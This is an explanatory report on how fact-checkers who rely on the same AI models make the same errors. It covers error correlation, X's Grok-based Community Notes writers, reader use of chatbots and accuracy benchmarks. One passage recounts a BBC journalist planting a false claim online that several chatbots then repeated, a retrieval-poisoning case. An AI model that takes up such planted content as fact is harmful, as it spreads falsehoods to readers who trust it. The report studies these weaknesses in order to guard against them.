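# Shared errors when newsrooms, platforms and readers fact-check with the same AI model

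## What a shared fact-checking error is

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the result. Charities and newsrooms do it by hand, but reporters, social media platforms and ordinary readers now also ask large language models (LLMs) whether claims are true. LLMs are programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions in writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on them. A checker is any person, tool or model that judges a claim, and a verdict is the checker's answer, such as true, false, mixed or not enough evidence.

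A shared error is the same wrong verdict on the same claim from two or more checkers. The claim may be true or false. In *Grok, is that Gaza?*, a report for the news agency AFP, Orsini and Mahieddine describe a photograph of a starving girl that an AFP photographer took in Gaza City in August 2025. Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, both wrongly placed it in Yemen, a shared error about a genuine picture. False agreement is a narrower kind of shared error, in which two checkers accept the same false claim. It matters most to anyone who relies on a second check to catch what the first one missed, because neither checker raises an objection that would signal the mistake.

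### One false claim, three checks

In 2026 an AI-generated picture circulated of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight from which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was then routinely putting the claims it was investigating to several chatbots. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from three different companies, all called the picture real. (Google objected that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. OpenAI made a similar point about the channel, and added that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image files.)

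Suppose a reporter in a hurry asks a chatbot whether that picture is genuine, gets a yes and publishes it. The story reaches X, where some users flag it as doubtful. X has a system called Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts, and X shows a note once enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Developers can also enrol automated accounts, known as AI note writers, which look up eligible posts and propose notes. One of these accounts picks up the post, runs a search, finds nothing to correct and writes nothing. A reader who still has doubts then asks a chatbot and gets the same yes. The picture has now passed three checks without an objection. The public can't see that the second check happened, because a post that an AI note writer examined and let through looks exactly like one that no one examined.

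Now suppose that each check accepts 10% of the false claims that reach it. The figure is for illustration only. If the three err independently, so that a failure at one check has no bearing on the next, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of false claims, which is 0.1%. If all three are one model giving one answer, they fail together on 10%. For 1,000 false claims, the two cases work out like this:

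| Of 1,000 false claims | Three independent checks | One model, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check accepts the claim | 729 | 900 |
| One check accepts it | 243 | 0 |
| Two checks accept it | 27 | 0 |
| All three accept it | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 300 | 300 |

As the bottom row shows, sharing a model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer claims. A reader who asks only one chatbot gets 100 claims wrong in either column. The people who lose out are those who expect a later check to catch what an earlier one missed.

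The top row shows the benefit of a shared model. On 900 claims the reporter, the platform and the reader all get the right answer, and nobody has to work out which of several conflicting verdicts to trust. The case against sharing therefore depends entirely on the claims the model gets wrong.

Real checkers fall somewhere between the two columns, because even copies of the same model sometimes answer differently. Researchers measure this with an error correlation, which shows how much more often two checkers are wrong together than they would be by chance; 0 means no link and 1 means they always fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it for LLMs forecasting the answers to 50 questions. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, and the figure for different model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83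 for Mistral. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of all ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

The 0.68 correlation comes from forecasting, so it does not carry over directly to fact-checking, but it gives a sense of scale. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have that correlation, both would accept about 7% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. Measured agreement means little without that baseline.

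### The steps of a fact-check

Checking whether a claim is true takes several steps, and an error can enter at any of them. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes the steps its human fact-checkers follow. They choose a claim, giving priority to those most likely to cause harm, and work out what the speaker meant. They ask the speaker for a source, gather evidence and sometimes consult experts. Then they write a conclusion, and a second researcher reviews it before publication.

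Software already plays a large part in choosing which claims get checked. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the charity's tools scan newspapers, broadcasts and social media and score each claim for how much it deserves a fact-checker's time. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use them. If the tools score a claim too low, all of these organisations are a little less likely to see it, and the omission leaves no verdict that anyone could later find to be wrong. An LLM may also split a complicated claim into parts before checking it, which is the first stage in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). If the model drops or garbles a part, every later step checks the wrong sentence.

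The next step is finding evidence. Full Fact aims for at least two sources on the central claim and prefers data tables and legal documents to press releases. For an LLM, this step is retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and passes them to the model before it answers. The model may write the search query, choose which results to open and summarise them.

Then the checker weighs the evidence against the claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) use three common labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. One of their examples is an LLM's statement that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. A source says that users currently pay nothing, so the label is refuted. They also date every judgment, since a claim about who runs a company can be true in January and false in March. Their human annotators chose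 "not enough information" for 29% of 1,913 claims, even though almost every claim came with pages to read. An abstention is a checker's decision not to give a verdict because the evidence does not settle the claim. In a series of checks, an abstention is much more useful than a confident wrong answer because the next checker can see that the question is still open.

The last step is the verdict, usually with an explanation. An LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to an automated fact-checking contest where the task was to write the article once the verdict was known. The system gives a small LLM the professional fact-checker's verdict and has it write towards that conclusion, with citations. This is reasonable for the contest, but it also means that a fluent, well-referenced justification can be written after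 the verdict is settled. Two chatbots that offer different reasons may therefore still share the same error.

An AI note writer does most of these steps without a person in between. Li and Bakker built one and ran it on X for three months (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). It searched the web and X, judged whether the evidence warranted a note, wrote the note, applied quality filters and submitted it. It published 1,614 notes. Human raters then voted on them, but they could vote only on existing notes, so they had no way to correct a wrong decision not to submit one.

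In February 2025, Full Fact said it used LLMs only to find and match claims. "We never ask it 'Is this claim true?'" Models have improved a great deal since then. The reporter and the reader in the example do ask that question.

### Answers from training and answers from documents

An LLM can answer using only what it learned in training, which researchers call closed-book answering, or it can also use retrieved documents. The difference matters for shared errors because every copy of a model has the same training and therefore the same gaps, while the retrieved documents can vary from one check to the next.

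The most obvious gap in a model's knowledge is what has changed since its training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models they tested were trained, such as footballers' clubs and company figures. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. Search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. The same weakness has appeared on X. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note that placed an incident of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Raters voted the note down.

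Web search does not remove the problem, though. On 8 August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked a chatbot model with live web search whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of the pages and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model had relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. The researchers also tested seven model set-ups on identical search results. Across all seven, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened.

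Search results can affect a fact-check more than the choice of model. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 claims under an identical prompt and changed only the evidence. The model scored 81.0% with the claim alone, 38.1% with pages from a simple keyword search, and 87.3% with evidence selected by human annotators. The sample is small, and the 81.0% may overstate the model's ability, because the claims come from published fact-checks that may have been in its training data. The keyword-search pages also lowered the score on a second set of 55 climate claims, but the differences were much smaller: 69.1% with the claim alone, 60.0% with the search pages, and 70.9% with the annotators' evidence.

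What a model learned in training can override the documents it is given. Walters and colleagues studied a small open model, Qwen3-8B, that still named a footballer's old club after being given his current Wikipedia page. They found that the new club led for part of the computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. If newsrooms give the same model different documents, its errors will be less alike, but how much less depends on how often the model follows the documents.

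### What checkers can share

The most obvious thing two checkers can share is the model itself. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) apply the farming comparison, in which a single crop can fall to a single disease, to cases where everyone relies on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the idea to systems that share components such as training data.

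Products with different names can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so someone who consulted both would have thought they were getting an independent second opinion.

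Checkers can also share a maker or a base model, an earlier model that a company trains further to produce new ones. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image recognition to a related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. On a leaderboard of 349 models, having the same maker and having the same underlying architecture were each associated with about seven points more agreement on wrong answers. So another version of a chatbot from the same company is not a very independent checker.

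Evidence is a different source of shared error because it lies outside the models. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article by Germain, describes how he planted a false claim online that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. Futurism reported that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were all repeating the claim, though Claude was not. ChatGPT and Gemini use different models from rival companies, but they made the same error because they drew on the same false article.

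Shared evidence can correct an error just as quickly. Once Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had called the picture real changed its answer. But two Gemini models kept saying that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was real after Full Fact had debunked it.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which of these things two checkers have in common. Full Fact's list covers 33 claims on which at least one model went wrong before the charity published its check. On 12 of them, models from two or more companies gave the same wrong answer, but the match may not come from anything the models share. In seven of the 12, the question was whether a fake image or video was real, so any models that got it wrong would give the same answer. In the other five, the rumour that Full Fact was checking may itself have suggested the wrong place or date.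 On four more claims the models were wrong in different ways. For example, Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people fleeing fuel shortages in Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

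## Listing who relies on which model

Judging whether two fact-checks could fail together requires knowing what each one relies on. An inventory of dependence records this in a table with one row for each newsroom, platform or group of readers. The columns list the task given to the model, the model and its version, the source of the evidence, and who reviews the output.

The task column should separate tools that find claims from tools that give verdicts, because their errors have different effects. Two newsrooms that use the same claim-finding tool may overlook the same claim, but each still reaches its own verdict on the claims it checks. If they share a tool that gives verdicts, they can publish the same mistake. A user who relies on a model for both tasks needs two rows.

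The model column needs a version and a date as well as a name, because a company can replace a chatbot's model without changing the brand. Often nobody outside the company knows which model a product runs on. The entry should then read "undisclosed" and not be left blank, because someone may later take a blank to mean "different from the others", when two undisclosed models could easily be the same one.

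The reviewer column should list software as well as people, since a second model that filters the first one's drafts is also a reviewer. Noting how much each reviewer sees also helps, because an editor who reads only the answers the software marks as doubtful will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### Newsrooms

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* gives the widest view of professional fact-checkers. The network is part of the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school. It surveyed its members in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. Of these, 53.3% had built AI tools into their work during 2025, and another 27.7% had tested them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% in 2024. Respondents most often used AI for research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%).

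Using a model to find sources or translate can introduce errors into a verdict that a person writes. If two fact-checkers ask the same chatbot where to look, they may start from the same pages. If they translate a speech with the same model, they may both check something the speaker didn't say.

The published results cover what members use AI for but not which models they use, so the model column is marked "undisclosed" for most of these organisations. Their readers often can't tell either. Of the 130 organisations that answered a question about disclosure, 40% told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check and 4.6% did not. Another 51.5% said the question didn't apply, which suggests that many consider their use of AI too minor to mention.

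For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from 28 organisations. Some chatted with an LLM, others had built in-house systems, and some organisations ran fact-checking chatbots for the public. Each of these uses needs its own row. A public chatbot puts a fact-checking organisation's name on answers that an LLM writes, so readers could mistake them for human checks. The interviewees described LLMs as assistants in work that people lead. They also complained that it was hard to trace where an answer had come from, so the evidence column is difficult to fill in even for the people using the tool.

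Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, is one of the few newsrooms whose fact-checking tool has been publicly described in some detail. It has one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world but publishes too many articles to check them all. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, a fact-checker pastes an article into the tool, which picks out statements of fact, such as names, dates and places. AI agents compare each statement with what the model learned in training and with web search results, then give it a confidence score. Fact-checkers investigate the statements with low scores.

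Der Spiegel's tool belongs with those that give verdicts, even though a person makes the final decision, because it raises no alert when a wrong statement gets a high score. The case study describes the models only as ones "like GPT" and gives no version. It is also old. It is undated, but it mentions a training event on Friday 1 November, which points to 2024, when the tool was still in beta. An editor at Der Spiegel could quickly update this row with information that outsiders don't have.

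Full Fact's claim-finding software, which other organisations pay to license, processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. It uses Google's language model BERT to label types of claim and discard those that nobody can check, such as predictions. A second step looks for sentences that repeat a claim Full Fact has already checked. This step now includes a generative model, which Full Fact doesn't name. It comes closer to giving a verdict than the rest of the process because it links an existing conclusion to a new sentence.

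### Platforms

X has gone furthest in automating checks and has published the most about how it does so. It admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It believed that hobbyists and researchers ran the AI accounts. An inventory drawn up that month would have had eight rows with undisclosed models, and someone might have counted them as eight separate checkers.

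Most of that output turned out to come from X itself. In the autumn X's engineers published a paper and the code for a system they call the Community Writer. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an item written with Indicator's staff, reports that in September the six accounts running it wrote 55% of all the notes that raters found helpful, and more than 90% of the notes from AI writers. (Counts vary with what they include. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* also counts notes that an AI starts and people then refine, and by that measure the AI share peaked at 58.84% on 5 May.)

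*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Writer drafts notes with two models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Both can search the web, open pages and images, and read public posts on X. CN Grok also receives the posts that users most often suggest as sources. Several filters then decide which drafts to submit, and one of them, a customised Grok model, predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. The Community Writer's row should therefore list Grok as both writer and reviewer, followed by human raters. The engineers stopped updating the system for four weeks in June 2026 so that their measurements would describe a single version, and X may well have changed the models since.

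The paper also reports that in June the two models worked on 116,599 posts from XXL, the largest of the feeds that supply the system, and drafted no note for about 40,000 of them. After filtering, the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts. A model may draft no note because the post needs no correction or because it can't find good enough sources. Readers see no note either way, so they can't tell whether the model reached a verdict or abstained.

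People still write many notes. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI note. On another 42%, no human had proposed a note, so the only proposed explanation came from an AI, usually Grok. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write their own, which may often be true.

Other people can run AI note writers too. By June, 65 accounts had begun X's admission process, 32 had gone on to submit notes to raters and 19 were still active, some of them X's own. One newer writer belongs to DiResta, a researcher who has studied election rumours over several cycles. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes how the bot uses several models, which it doesn't name, to draft and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submitting it. The bot's access to evidence is limited because state and local government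 websites often block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. Reading posts on X would cost extra. Miller and colleagues stress that their system uses the same public interface and quotas as everyone else's, but this doesn't contradict DiResta's complaint about the cost, because X doesn't have to pay for its own access.

Much less is public about the other platforms. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own version of Community Notes there, though it still pays fact-checkers in other countries. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that these notes covered just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. TikTok has a similar feature in the United States called Footnotes. Bozkurt, Mosleh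 and Margetts report in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) that TikTok has announced plans to moderate it with a mix of automation and people, but they name no model. The model column should read "undisclosed" for both companies.

### Readers

Readers are the hardest group to list because surveys usually record which product a person uses, not which model. Surveys also define checking differently. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that 10% of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 33% asked chatbots to judge whether a news source was reliable, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed.

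Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the United States, where 24.3% of 1,000 adults said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone. The two results don't conflict, because Verasight's question set no time limit, so a single use was enough to count, and it asked about claims instead of sources. The Reuters Institute's figure is probably a better estimate of how many people check claims with a chatbot in a given week, although it leaves out people who check claims but don't use chatbots for news.

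The American market is also fairly concentrated. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude (reported in The Next Web, 2026). The shares overlap because some people use more than one chatbot.

The evidence column for readers depends on whether they open the sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap is mostly because only 9% of people in those markets got news from chatbots. A little under half of that group said they regularly clicked through, but the real share is probably lower because people tend to overstate this kind of habit.

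Researchers can watch readers check claims only on X, where anyone can tag Grok in a reply and the answer is public. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, just after the feature began. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something. Most users (76.8%) asked only once in that period, and the median reply got 44 views, so a single wrong answer from Grok usually reaches few people. But a false claim that spreads widely can prompt many people to ask about it separately, and they all consult the same model.

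A later study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), looked only at requests for verification. It took a 10% random sample of replies to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample held 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day in total. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that were neither replies nor deleted, 84.4% had received no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display.

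Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. When a note appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 of the 968 displayed notes were up before anyone asked Grok. So for most of these posts, Grok was the first check a reader could get on X, and usually the only one.

Part of the gap comes from X's rules. Contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X never displays it. They wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true, so about half the time a doubtful reader was asking about a post that Community Notes could not publicly confirm.

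Most of Grok's answers also didn't identify their sources. Wack and Warren used another LLM, Claude, to sort the answers by sourcing. It found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Readers therefore usually can't tell from a reply whether Grok and a newsroom relied on the same article.

### The inventory filled in

The table brings these users together.

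| User | Task | Model and version | Source of evidence | Who reviews the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most fact-checking organisations (2025) | Research, translation, some writing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Their own staff |
| Der Spiegel (about 2024, in beta) | Gives provisional verdicts | "Like GPT", no version | Training and web search | Fact-checkers, for low-scoring statements |
| Users of Full Fact AI | Finds and matches claims | BERT and an unnamed generative model | News, broadcasts, podcasts, social media, earlier fact-checks | Fact-checkers |
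| X's Community Writer (June 2026) | Decides whether to write a note, and drafts it | Grok 4.20 and CN Grok | Web and X posts | Filters, one of them a Grok model, then human raters |
| DiResta's note writer (October 2026) | Drafts notes on US elections | Several, unnamed | Web pages that admit bots | DiResta, then human raters |
| Meta and TikTok notes | Help from AI unclear | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Human raters |
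| People who tag Grok on X (early 2026) | Gives a verdict | Grok, no version | Named in 30.4% of answers | The person asking |
| People who use other chatbots | Gives a verdict | Mostly ChatGPT in the US, versions unknown | Training, sometimes web search | The person asking |

Grok is the only model family that certainly appears in more than one row, and the two rows are linked. X decides which posts to offer AI note writers partly from signs that users doubt them, including replies such as "@grok is this true?" If Grok wrongly tells a reader that a false post is accurate, the reader's question still helps to put the post in front of the Community Writer, which checks it with two more versions of Grok. If they make the same mistake, no note appears, and the reader may take its absence as independent confirmation that the post is accurate.

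Bobek and colleagues found that in early 2025, posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note. X has since opened Community Notes to AI writers, so their result describes an earlier arrangement. An outside AI note writer or a human contributor can still add a note.

If a newsroom checks an article with a GPT model and a reader then asks ChatGPT about it, both may also be relying on the same model or closely related ones. No public source establishes how often this happens. An editor can at least ask the newsroom's suppliers which model they use and record the answer.

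### The human fact-checkers who remain

The Duke Reporters' Lab counts fact-checking projects worldwide. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) lists 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than double the figure of ten years ago. In 2025, 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

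Most of these teams are small. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees. The network reports sizes in bands, and counting each organisation at the bottom of its band gives at least 1,400 full-time employees across all 141. The real total could be much higher because the top band has no upper limit, though presumably not all of these employees check facts. In 2025, 38.3% of the organisations cut staff and 23.4% added staff, almost the reverse of 2024.

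Money is the main worry. Of the organisations that answered, 22.6% called themselves financially sustainable, 67.2% said they were vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. Many of the human checks outside the United States therefore depend on Meta's willingness to keep paying for them.

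Wack and Warren cite a collection of 117,993 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. X users send Grok about 8,000 requests a day, so they reach that number in roughly two weeks. Many of those requests concern the same posts, and a published fact-check takes far more work than a one-minute reply, so the comparison only shows how few claims people could ever check by hand.

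Models also draw on what the remaining fact-checkers publish. In the network's survey, 62.8% of organisations said they did not block AI companies' web crawlers, and 14.6% said they did. DiResta's note writer can't open many official websites, so a fact-checker's article may be its only usable source on a new election rumour.

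## Judging how accurate a model's fact-checks are

Two checkers can't fail together more often than the more accurate one fails. If a newsroom's model accepts 5% of false claims and a reader's chatbot accepts 30%, at most 5% of false claims can get past both, however similar the two are. Anyone judging the risk of shared errors therefore needs an error rate for each checker, measured on the kind of claim it will be used to check.

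Published error rates vary widely. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of questions about the day's news wrong in February 2026. Three months later, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the answers of four chatbots, including Gemini, had "failed" on 90% of election questions. The two tests asked different questions and defined failure differently, so both figures can be right.

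### Reading an accuracy figure

A model's accuracy score applies only to the kind of claim it was tested on. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put ten false claims that were spreading online to 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Because all ten claims were false, a chatbot that rejected every claim would have had a perfect score. Wrongly rejecting true claims matters on X, where Grok judged about half of the posts that users questioned to be true.

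Someone also has to decide what the right answer is. It may come from a fact-checking organisation's published verdict, people hired for the study or the wording of a news article. Sometimes another model marks the answers. Forum AI, the company behind the test that Bloomberg reported, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and had AI judges mark the answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that the company adjusted these judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time.

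Forum AI's results also depend on what counts as a failure. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error, and counting biased answers and poorly chosen sources as failures raises the figure to 90%. Neither figure measures how often the verdict was wrong, because an answer can reach the right verdict and still get a date wrong.

Abstentions can greatly affect a model's measured error rate. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that leading chatbots returned false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Some of this increase may reflect fewer refusals, since NewsGuard explained that the chatbots had often refused to answer in the earlier year but answered every prompt in 2025. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 false claims, repeats 18, refuses to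 answer 30 and debunks the other 52. Its error rate is 18% of all the claims but 26% of those it answered. A useful test reports the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

Results also depend on how researchers access a model. Most use the developer interface, or API, which lets them choose a version and have a program send it thousands of questions. The app that the public uses may have different instructions and search settings, so it may do better or worse than the API. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, a study of fact-check requests on X, found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers more often through the API than through the public bot. Google, however, told Full Fact that its public Gemini site did better than the models the charity had accessed through the API.

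Finally, the score can depend heavily on the model version. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 85.0% of questions correctly, while its older, smaller GPT-4o mini answered 69.0% correctly. A headline about "ChatGPT's accuracy" could refer to either. A company can also change the search engine that a version uses, so a reported score needs a test date as well as a version.

### How the mix of claims changes the score

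Suppose a model is right about 95% of viral falsehoods, 80% of routine political claims and 50% of breaking-news claims (these rates are invented). A research team tests it on 1,000 claims from fact-checkers' archives, where breaking news is rare. An editor then uses it on 1,000 claims that reach a busy news desk, most of them only hours old.

| Kind of claim | Model is right | Archive claims | Right | News-desk claims | Right |
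|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral falsehoods | 95% | 400 | 380 | 100 | 95 |
| Routine political claims | 80% | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| Breaking news | 50% | 100 | 50 | 700 | 350 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 1,000 | 605 (60.5%) |

The model's accuracy on each type of claim is the same in both settings, but its overall score falls by more than 22 points because the desk sends it more of the types it often gets wrong. An editor can work out the score for any desk by multiplying each of the three rates by that desk's share of such claims and adding the results, but can't do this from the 83% alone.

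Suppose the model abstained on 200 of the 350 breaking-news claims it didn't get right on the news desk, and gave a wrong verdict on the other 150. If the scorer leaves out abstentions, the model's accuracy is 605 out of 800, or 75.6%. If the scorer counts them as errors, its accuracy stays at 60.5%, although the model gave 195 wrong verdicts in both cases.

### Political claims that already have a verdict

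*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests on political claims. The researchers asked 15 models to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, gave to claims between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact uses six ratings, ranging from "True" to "Pants on fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest dated from March 2025. The researchers accessed them all through APIs and compared them on the same 6,137 claims.

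Some models answered from training alone, while others could search the web or were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All 15 also rated each claim again with six summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a search program chose for their similarity to the claim. The table gives the share of claims that each of seven of these models rated exactly as PolitiFact did.

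| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | Not tested | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | Not tested | 85% |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning) | 42% | Not tested | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | Not tested | 41% |

The scores in the first column are very low. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the claims "False", so a program that answered "False" every time would have scored 31%, more than GPT-4o scored from training. The task is hard partly because the scale has six points. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% after researchers merged the ratings into true and false. But 60% of the claims in DeVerna's sample have one of the three lowest ratings, so a program that always answers "False" would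 score 60% on a merged scale.

Reasoning helped a little. Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts on macro F1, by 0.06 on average, and Google's did slightly worse. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1. For each of the six ratings, it combines how often the model was right when it used that rating with how many of the claims that deserved the rating received it. It averages the six results, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

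Web search had a much larger effect, but only for OpenAI's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with search than without, and it gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Its 77% score therefore partly measures how often it found PolitiFact's rating.

The same applies even more to the last column. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the right summary was among the six 98% of the time, so a model could score well by matching the claim to its summary and copying the rating. That is a useful skill, and the smallest Llama model mostly lacked it, but it doesn't require weighing evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because the right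 information included the verdict.

The highest score, 92%, came from GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries. It correctly identified only 64% of the "Pants on fire" claims, and 15% of the claims it called "False" had another rating. It was probably rating many ridiculous falsehoods as merely "False", which would do a newsroom little harm. In both the exact-match score and macro F1, that mistake counts as much as calling a true claim false.

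Models could abstain by answering "Not enough information", which is not a PolitiFact rating. The accuracy figures counted this answer as wrong, while macro F1 left the label out of its average. Most models abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, and they often gave a rating even when the search program had failed to find the right summary.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a headline improvement in accuracy of 233%, but that figure is the average relative rise in macro F1 when models received the summaries. Relative rises look biggest where the starting score is lowest. GPT-4o with web search gained only 21% because its macro F1 was already 0.76.

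All 15 models are now more than a year and a half old, and current ones would very likely do better. The choice of claims is a more lasting limitation, because most had been on PolitiFact's website for months or years before the test, and the researchers didn't examine how the models handle breaking news.

### When fact-checkers disagree

Most posts on X have no published verdict to compare an AI model's answer with. Renault, Mosleh and Rand hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of 2025 posts that users had asked to have checked, then compared those ratings with the verdicts of AI bots. In the early version of the study, which used 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

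The latest version of Wack and Warren's paper uses 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These figures replace the earlier ones and change the conclusion. Grok trailed the humans by almost ten percentage points in the early version and by 1.4 in the latest. The smaller gap could easily be due to chance with 188 posts. The sample changed between versions, so neither Grok's rise from 54.5% to 57.9% nor the fall in agreement among fact-checkers is evidence of a change in ability.

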